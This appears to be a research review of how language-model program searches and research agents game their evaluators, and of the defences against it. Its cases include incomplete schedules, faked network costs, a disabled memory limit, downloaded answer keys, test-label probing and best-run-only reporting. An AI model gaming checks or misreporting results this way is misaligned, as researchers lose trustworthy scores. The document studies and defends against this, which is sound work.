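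In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all contained the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The children of such a program usually inherit its inflated score, which was more than four times that of the best complete schedule, so its descendants soon displace other programs. A population that kept only its 40 highest-scoring programs, the number OpenEvolve held in these experiments, would have consisted entirely of programs with this exploit.

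The run then uses the rest of its budget on variants of a program that does not do the task. Auditing the results afterwards can remove the exploit from the final comparison, but it can't recover the legitimate programs the run would otherwise have produced. In three runs, all the top programs used the exploit, and Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs.

Independent sampling doesn't build new programs from earlier ones, so an exploit cannot spread in this way. It also seems to have missed the three-transaction exploit, since a ratio of 5.06 implies that its best program scored about 4,200, even with 8,000 attempts in the pool. Evolution may have reached the exploit more easily because leaving out just a few transactions raises the score a little, as OpenEvolve's winner shows.

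### Why more runs find more exploits

If 5 per cent of runs find an exploit, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs finds it is $1 - 0.95^k$. That is 14 per cent for three runs, 40 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for forty. An engineer who keeps only the best result across all runs will end up with the exploit if even one run finds it.

Small experiments can therefore leave a fault unnoticed for a long time. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three search systems with two language models on a transaction-scheduling task from the same family of benchmarks, running each combination three times. The average scores were between about 3,600 and 4,200, so none of the 18 runs can have produced a program that scored 21,277. The paper argues that this kind of research suits automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that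 a load balancer schedules every task. Such a check is easy to write, but researchers may not notice that it is missing.

Oved and colleagues see the discovery as a reason to run more searches, because the extra runs test the evaluator as well as the strategies. This only works if someone inspects the winning strategies; otherwise, the extra runs make it more likely that the reported result is an exploit.

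The choice of language model may also affect how often winning schedulers are incomplete. Oved and colleagues found that all 118 winning schedulers they checked from Gemini 2.5 Flash were complete, while three of the 120 from GPT-5 mini were not. If both models had the same underlying rate of incomplete winners, 118 complete schedulers would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the difference is suggestive but could be chance.

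### Similar faults in other evaluators

The same audit covered all five tasks in the study. The table shows the number of GPT-5 mini runs whose best program failed to do the task or misreported its result.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
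| Cloudcast | Plans that understated their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Servers that answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Exploits were most common on PRISM but did not harm the comparison there, because the logs recorded how many requests each program served and the researchers excluded the failures. The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their evaluators checked the output itself, for example by confirming that every point lay inside the triangle.

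Cheng and colleagues describe another exploit in a load balancer for mixture-of-experts models. These language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the balancer spreads copies of them over several graphics processors so that each processor does a similar amount of work. One candidate balanced the load extremely well by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. The researchers corrected the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In a separate task involving systems of cooperating agents, some candidates scored well by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

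Exploits have also inflated published results. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. It reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside readers tested the kernels and found that some of the gains were false. Sakana then said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company strengthened its evaluator and said it would revise the paper.

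An evaluator can be free of bugs and still use the wrong score. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) searched for algorithms that reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from its later state. Its first score was the correlation between the reconstructed and true distributions, averaged equally over all length scales. The search found algorithms that gained a little accuracy at small scales but lost a great deal at large ones, where the signal cosmologists need is strongest.

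The average correlation can rise even when the correlation at large scales falls. Suppose there are ten bands of scale, two of them large. If the correlation falls by 0.20 in both large bands and rises by 0.06 in the other eight, the average rises by 0.008. Li and colleagues called the resulting algorithms scientifically useless despite their high scores. They added a penalty for poor correlation at large scales and report that this effectively eliminated the problem.

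*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study from AlphaEvolve's developer, Google DeepMind, followed 11 mathematicians using the system through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure but gives no count. In one example, a program returned a new kind of list that gave the wrong length. Another user found that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often exploiting the evaluator.

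### Checking the output

The most direct defence is to check that each candidate has done the whole task before scoring it. For the scheduler, this means counting the transactions, which takes almost no time. Running the check during the search also keeps exploits out of the population. ShinkaEvolve allows only programs that pass its correctness check to become parents, while OpenEvolve has no such filter. However, a filter excludes only the faults that its check detects. The three-transaction schedule would have passed because the evaluator marked it correct.

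The penalty for failing a check has to outweigh what a candidate gains by failing it. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because a broken program may contain a useful idea. They found that repairing a program with a syntax error improved the final result on transaction scheduling by a factor of 1.1. But halving the score of the three-transaction schedule would leave it above 10,600, more than twice the score of the best complete schedule. A safer rule would rank every incomplete schedule below every complete one and use the reduced scores only to compare incomplete schedules with each other.

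When researchers find a fault in the evaluator after a search, they can re-run the saved programs under a stricter check. Oved and colleagues went through each search in order and re-ran a program only if its recorded score beat the best valid score so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They point out that storing the share of the task each candidate completed would have made even these re-runs unnecessary.

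Re-running a program does not reveal a false score if the evaluator repeats its mistake. Cloudcast's evaluator calculated the cost of a plan from network data supplied by the candidate, so a program that supplied false data got the same low cost every time. The researchers caught this only by comparing the supplied network with the real one. Removing the exploit reduced EvoX's lead over independent sampling at equal tokens from 8 to 5 per cent. The audit could not cover seven of the winning Cloudcast programs because they would not run again.

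Researchers comparing search methods also need to apply the same check to each method's winner. If they check only the new method's winner, they may remove its exploits while leaving the baseline's in place.

### Restricting what a candidate can change

An engineer can open one part of a program to edits and lock the rest. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits became considerably more frequent and subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file, although they give no counts. On PRISM, one rewritten program removed its own memory limit and continued despite the resulting error. If edits had been restricted, the engineer could have put the limit in the locked part. On Cloudcast, a rewritten program left out some of the data it had to send, which cut the apparent cost by 90 per cent.

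Even when candidates cannot change the evaluator's code, a false result can still pass a weak check. The mathematicians' searches could not modify AlphaEvolve's evaluation function, but exploits were still common. The list with the wrong length worked without access to the evaluator's code, because the evaluator accepted what the list reported without verifying it. The incomplete schedule also exploited a missing check, and code in the editable part of a program could return such a schedule.

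The restriction also limits how much a child can differ from its parent, which may contribute to premature convergence. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before that switch, they advise removing any code the search does not need to change.

### A second model that inspects candidates

Some exploits are easier to recognise in the code than in the output. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a search system in which a second language model reads each scored candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

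The Vesper experiments used the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the cheaper of the two models that wrote candidates. Each row of the table gives the average number of candidates over two runs and the best valid score from either run.

| Model writing the candidates | Inspector | Candidates | Flagged (%) | Best valid score |
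|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, inspection reduced the number of candidates by a quarter, because each one used about a third more tokens. In another comparison, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the inspector flagged 16.6 per cent of candidates, and the best score was 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helps when the stronger model writes the candidates, but the final result was no better with inspection in either comparison.

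Without an inspector, the stronger model's searches reported scores above ten billion. The researchers removed these afterwards by rejecting every score above 3, and a short calculation shows that this rule can never reject an honest packing. The circles' total area, $\pi \sum r_i^2$, cannot exceed the area of the square, which is 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so

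$$\sum r_i \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

A limit like this takes no tokens to apply, and applying it during the search would also have kept these candidates from becoming parents. But it catches only absurd scores, so a program that falsely claimed 2.64 would pass and appear to have set a record. Many tasks also have no known upper limit.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. They compared only two models on one task, and their exploit rates count the inspector's flags without reporting how many were correct. The cheaper model produced no impossible scores, which does support the difference. But access to the evaluator may matter as much as ability. The same GPT-5.2-Codex wrote about 1,500 candidates per run in OpenEvolve, and none of the best scores was impossible. In OpenEvolve it gave a single reply to each prompt, whereas in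 Vesper it worked as an agent that could open, edit and run files in a repository that included the evaluation code.

Even a good inspector will miss some exploits. If it catches each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of catching every exploit in a run that produces 26, and a single missed exploit could take over the population. In practice, an inspector will often catch or miss near-identical copies together, so the result depends mostly on whether it can detect each kind of exploit. It may also reject legitimate programs that use unfamiliar methods, which are often the programs a search most needs.

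An F1 score reflects both missed exploits and false alarms. An inspector model with a score of 0.65, for example, might miss 35 of every 100 exploits, and 35 of every 100 of its reports might be false alarms. Such a model could help a person decide where to look, but the lack of a report would be weak evidence that a result is legitimate.

### Human inspection

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to account for in the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert saw at once that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock that no experienced person would accept. Similarly, the jumping creature on a pole had improved its score nearly tenfold, and the researcher had to watch it move to discover why.

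Reading the code is often impractical because an AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, some more than a thousand lines long. The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study mostly looked at what the programs had constructed, such as a set of points, and at pictures of it. They also watched the score over time to see whether the search was still making large strategic improvements or only gains small enough to be chance or rounding error.

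AlphaEvolve's developers tried to move some of this work to the start. A language model checks the planned experiment for known kinds of exploit, and users can test the evaluator on a few programs before starting a search that may last several days. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the model's warnings caught common faults, but new exploits still emerged during searches. Users therefore often ran a short experiment first, inspected its best results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

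Short trials are best at revealing exploits that a search finds easily. If an exploit appears in 5 per cent of full runs, there is an 86 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of three full runs, and shorter runs would probably miss it more often. Someone therefore also has to inspect the final winner, preferably with a check that the search could not use, such as the hidden evaluations now used for some research agents.

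## Research agents that search over whole training pipelines

A research agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer and work on a problem over many steps. On a machine-learning task, it can rewrite any part of the training pipeline, including data cleaning, features, architecture, training code and the rule for combining several models. It runs the new version and keeps it if the score improves. In many systems, the agent also writes the code that computes the score.

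### Old competitions as a benchmark

MLE-bench tests research agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle. An agent receives the training data and the task description, then submits predictions for a test set whose answers it does not have. The benchmark places the entry on the human leaderboard. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least bronze. For an entry ranked $R$ among $N$, the percentile rank is

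$$P = 100 \cdot \frac{N-R}{N-1}$$

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on this benchmark by Toledo and colleagues (2025), whose agent normally chose its final entry by validation score. Choosing by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. No contestant could choose this way, and part of the gain is luck, as with any choice made on test data, but the agent had often found a better pipeline than the one it submitted. Toledo and colleagues also found that longer searches could end with worse entries, an effect called overtuning.

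In these earlier systems, agents reported their own scores, usually from validation splits they had drawn themselves. A coding mistake could therefore determine the result of the whole search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether the answers would tie. Its code stored the true outcomes as words but set up the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the model predicted. If a search relies on this score, it will never replace the program as its best candidate, because no later program can beat a perfect score.

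### Hidden consistent evaluation

In AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, the agents that write the code do not score it. The system runs an evolutionary search with eight language-model agents as workers, each with its own graphics processor. When a worker becomes free, the system picks a parent from the population. It picks the candidate ranked $r$ among $N$ with probability proportional to $(N-r+1)^5$, which gives about the same selection pressure as tournaments of six. In 15 per cent of cases, it picks two parents to combine. The worker studies the parent's code, runs small experiments, fixes errors and submits a new program.

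Before the search starts, the system splits the labelled data at random, once, and uses the same split for every candidate:

- 80 per cent is training data, which the agents can see.
- 10 per cent is search data, which the system uses to score candidates.
- 10 per cent is selection data, which the system uses only to choose the final entry.

The agents never see the labels of the last two parts. The system runs each submitted program in a separate container and returns only its score on the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this hidden consistent evaluation. Its disadvantage is that the final entry trains on only 80 per cent of the data, whereas rival systems could use all of it.

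### What each part of AIRA2 contributes

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by removing one at a time and running each version three times on 30 of the competitions. The table gives the average percentile rank on the test data. The standard errors are 3.4 to 4.3 points, but they probably reflect differences between competitions more than between repeated runs, and all versions ran on the same competitions.

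| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four processors | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single model replies instead of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Self-reported scores instead of hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

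Hidden evaluation and the move from one processor to eight made the largest differences at 24 hours, and hidden evaluation made by far the largest difference at 72 hours. The paper's text gives the contribution of hidden evaluation as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the table implies 15.0 and 19.7.

After 24 hours, the full system, with hidden evaluation, had won gold in 32.2 per cent of runs, nearly the same as the 30.7 per cent for the version with self-reported scores. The gap was wider for medals of any colour, at 57.8 against 46.5 per cent. Hidden evaluation therefore seems mainly to rescue runs that would otherwise submit a poor pipeline. One would expect this pattern if some searches follow a false score and the others proceed normally.

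Evolution also mattered more here than in many of the program searches described earlier. Eight workers that started from scratch on every attempt improved quickly for a few hours and then almost stopped. After 72 hours, they were barely ahead of one worker that built on earlier candidates. The eight-worker versions with and without evolution had the same processors and time, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

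One run, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, shows what an agent can gain from building on earlier work. An agent made its network predict a second chemical property as well, and the score fell. The next agent saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the 9 hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It kept the idea, trained a larger network for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. A later agent added a data-preparation method from a much weaker candidate, and the run eventually reached gold. A search that discarded every change that lowered the score would have dropped the idea after the first attempt. Hambardzumyan and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it does not show how often such recoveries happen.

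With a newer language model, AIRA2 reached a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best rival, CobraAgent. But AIRA2 used eight processors and CobraAgent used one. After three hours, AIRA2 had used as much processor time as CobraAgent did in 24, and its percentile rank was 71.7. CobraAgent also won medals more often, in 78.9 per cent of runs compared with 72.2 per cent for AIRA2 at 24 hours.

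### Whether the earlier overfitting was only noise

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the overfitting in earlier studies. Their main test compares choosing the final entry by its score on the search data with choosing it by its score on untouched selection data. If a search had overfitted the search data, the first rule should pick worse and worse entries as the search went on, while the second should pick better ones. But the entries kept improving under both rules, and the difference between the rules was marginal. Choosing by test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours.

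This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its search data within three days. It is weaker evidence about the earlier systems, because hidden evaluation fixes the split, moves the scoring code out of the agents' reach and hides the labels, all at the same time. Hiding the labels would also prevent an agent from fitting a model to them. Separating noise from memorisation would require a version with a fixed split and external scoring but visible labels, which the paper does not include.

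The decline that the paper sets out to explain is also small in its own data, and closer to a plateau. With self-reported scores, the percentile rank fell from 56.8 at 24 hours to 56.3 at 72 hours, while the medal rate rose by a point.

Using the same split for every candidate should help even if the agents make no mistakes. Suppose two pipelines are each 80 per cent accurate, and on a tenth of all examples one is right and the other is wrong. If each is scored on its own sample of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If both are scored on the same 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.0 points. A fixed split therefore reduces the role of luck in determining the winner, although the search still selects for whatever luck remains. Keeping the candidate with the luckiest split is a way of overfitting, so "noise" and "overfitting" are not really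 competing explanations here.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why repeated use of a validation set often does so little harm. A search may use hundreds of validation scores, but the strategy it ends with is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A list that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

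The test used three agents, all running on Claude Opus. An explorer searched for a good model using validation scores. A compressor read the explorer's records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. If the reproducer's model does as well as the explorer's, everything useful the explorer learned from the validation data must have fitted into the summary.

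The mathematics works by counting. Suppose there are $M$ possible summaries. Since nothing else from the validation data reaches the reproducer, at most $M$ models can result, and the validation data have no influence on what is in that list. For any one of these models, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error rate on $n$ validation examples differs from its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Multiplying by $M$ covers the whole list. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

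$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list has a validation error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The bound depends on the number of possible summaries only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the length of the summary.

This guarantee is loose for actual summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32-token summaries, 5,000 validation examples and $\delta$ = 0.05, $\varepsilon$ is about 20 percentage points. The formula counts every string of 32 tokens, including gibberish, while the compressor chooses among far fewer sensible descriptions. Nobody has yet worked out how to count only those, so support for the explanation comes from the experiments.

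Bertran and colleagues used eight tasks, including census data, image classification, language modelling and training a reward model. Each time the explorer reached a new best validation score, they compressed its strategy into a summary, which gave 41 strategies. With 32-token summaries, the reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of them and failed on two from ImageNet and one from CIFAR-10. Reproducers with an empty summary performed only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried information.

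In the language-modelling task, the explorer's final strategy differed from the default settings in about 30 ways. Its performance held up when the strategy was summarized in 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the summary no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

However, the criterion for a match was generous, since a reproducer passed if its validation result was no more than 5 per cent worse than the explorer's in relative terms. If the explorer is 94 per cent accurate, a reproducer with 89.3 per cent accuracy still passes, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The experiment shows that a short summary can convey most of a strategy's value, but it could miss a small gain that came from overfitting.

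### One bit of feedback at a time

Bertran and colleagues also limited the feedback the explorer received. They adapted a ladder mechanism that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. The evaluator compares each new model with the best one so far and returns "improved" or "not improved" instead of a score.

The same counting argument now applies to the replies. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the explorer may submit $T$ models, the history up to the $j$-th improvement depends only on which of the other $T-1$ submissions were the remaining $j-1$ improvements. The number of possible histories is therefore at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$, and the bound becomes

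$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln\left(\frac{2}{\delta_j}\binom{T-1}{j-1}\right)}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the share of the total error probability given to the $j$-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements and divided a total of 0.05 equally among the seven. With 5,000 validation examples, the true accuracy then lies within about 2.4 points of the validation accuracy at the first improvement. At the seventh, there are about 14 million possible histories, and the margin is about 4.7 points. If the evaluator returned exact accuracies instead, each reply could take 5,001 values, and the same argument would give a margin of more than 20 points by the fiftieth model.

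The margins hold for all seven improvements at once only if the researcher fixes both limits before the search starts. For classification, a sharper inequality narrows the margins when accuracy is far from 50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where the final model's validation accuracy was about 94 per cent, it reduced them from 4.7 points in both directions to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On the five classification tasks, the measured gaps between validation data and a separate holdout set ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, well inside these margins.

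On all eight tasks, the explorer did as well or slightly better on the holdout data when it received one-bit replies instead of full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent mostly chooses between strategies so different that it only needs to know which is better. A search that has to add up many small gains would not have this advantage, because the ladder still counts a lucky score as an improvement. The ladder does limit how far such luck can mislead a search.

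### When agents can read the validation examples

To see whether the agents would overfit if they could, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to do whatever it took to maximise validation performance. On five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and on two they added wrong labels. Of 102 new best models, 38 had validation results more than 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than their holdout results.

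The explorers did this by training on the validation examples, not by choosing among many models trained without them. The 38 cases therefore show what happens when agents have the labels and are told to exploit them, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of access.

Reproducers working from 128-token summaries could not match the validation results of any of the 38 overfitted models. They also failed for 6 of the other 64 models. Compression is therefore a useful check when someone suspects that an agent has trained on validation data. The test was easy, though, because the reproducers had no validation data to train on and were instructed to ignore any advice to use it.

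### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found little overfitting when an external evaluator kept the labels hidden. AIRA2 improved for three days while using the same search data. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiment, explorers saw exact scores for up to several hundred attempts, and their validation and holdout results stayed close. These results agree with the earlier studies of Kaggle contests and reused image benchmarks.

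They differ over what goes wrong without such an evaluator. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame inconsistent scoring, while the agents in Bertran and colleagues' stress test fitted the validation labels directly. Agents that draw their own splits and write their own scoring code are vulnerable to both problems. The claim that earlier overfitting was just noise may be right for agents that were trying to do the task honestly, but an agent with access to the labels may still fit them directly.

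Neither study provides much evidence about small data sets. The smallest validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had 5,000 examples. A competition with 2,000 labelled examples would leave AIRA2 only 200 for its search data. At that size, the ladder's margins would be five times as wide as with 5,000 examples, about 12 points at the first improvement and 23 at the seventh. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem once agents have more computing power.

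Hidden labels also offer no protection if the answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. After reading the code, they accepted only six of these results. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the original answers and looking them up. On another task, it had trained on data that included the test set. For the other three rejected results, it had started from pretrained models that had probably seen the benchmark or had already learned a nearly identical task. Four of the six accepted results were predictions of molecular properties, for which the agent trained its models from scratch.

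### Whether the gains carry over to other problems

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents' results hold up on new data from the same task, which doesn't establish that they are useful elsewhere. They ran six agents, each agent three times on each of 18 research tasks, with the same language model and code editor and 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation results, and the framework tested the best candidate once at the end.

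The agents improved the test score by an average of 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The validation and test improvements differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, counting differences in both directions. This difference is between about an eighth and a third of the test improvement, so most of the gain carries over to new data.

FML-bench also provides evidence about premature convergence. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, improved the test result by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.193 for the most elaborate agent, a tree search called AI Scientist v2. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried barely correlated with its final result. But Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth, behind nearly all the other agents, on tasks where they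 rarely did.

Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and branches out from several earlier candidates once its score stops improving. It scored 0.208. They had the idea after seeing the results on these 18 tasks and tested it on the same ones, so its small lead needs confirmation on new tasks.

Two studies at Anthropic tested whether methods found by agents work on other tasks. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as one trained on correct labels. On a data set of preferences between chat answers, two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods.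 The agents reached 0.97 after five days, for about $18,000.

The 0.97 is partly a validation score, because the agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. Some learned the correct label of an uncertain example by changing that one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The ladder mechanism would not prevent this, since feedback of "improved" reveals the label just as well, but its limit on submissions would cap how many labels an agent could learn. Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions stopped such behaviour only when it was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

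They therefore tried two of the methods on new mathematics and programming data sets, adjusting only the hyperparameters. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse there. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they did not get good enough predictions out of the production model, and that the method itself may still be sound.

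When agents worked on the mathematics data directly, they discovered that the most common answer to a problem is often the correct one. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the test data that Wen and colleagues had drawn from other sources, so that data alone would not have exposed them.

When all nine agents started with the same open-ended instructions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially training a model on its own predictions. The group kept exploring more approaches, improved faster and ended with a higher score when each agent received a different, vaguely worded direction. Different starting points can evidently prevent some premature convergence, even among copies of one model.

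The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had agents train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single one. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

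This is stronger evidence of transfer than the first study provides, but the new benchmarks measured the same behaviours as the old ones. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. It rejected methods that damaged abilities on a fixed list, so the accepted methods may have damaged abilities not on the list. Variety was low in this study too, at least on flattery, where 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

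### Agents that report only their best run

Agents can also inflate a result after the search is over. According to a preprint by Shah and colleagues, some research agents report only their best run. The best of several runs overstates the pipeline's performance, just as it does when one network is retrained repeatedly. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell how many runs it was chosen from.

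A hidden test set corrects the reported score but does not show readers the other nine runs. An external evaluator that logs every submission, as AIRA2's does, gives readers only a minimum count of runs, because it misses any that an agent makes in its own workspace before submitting.
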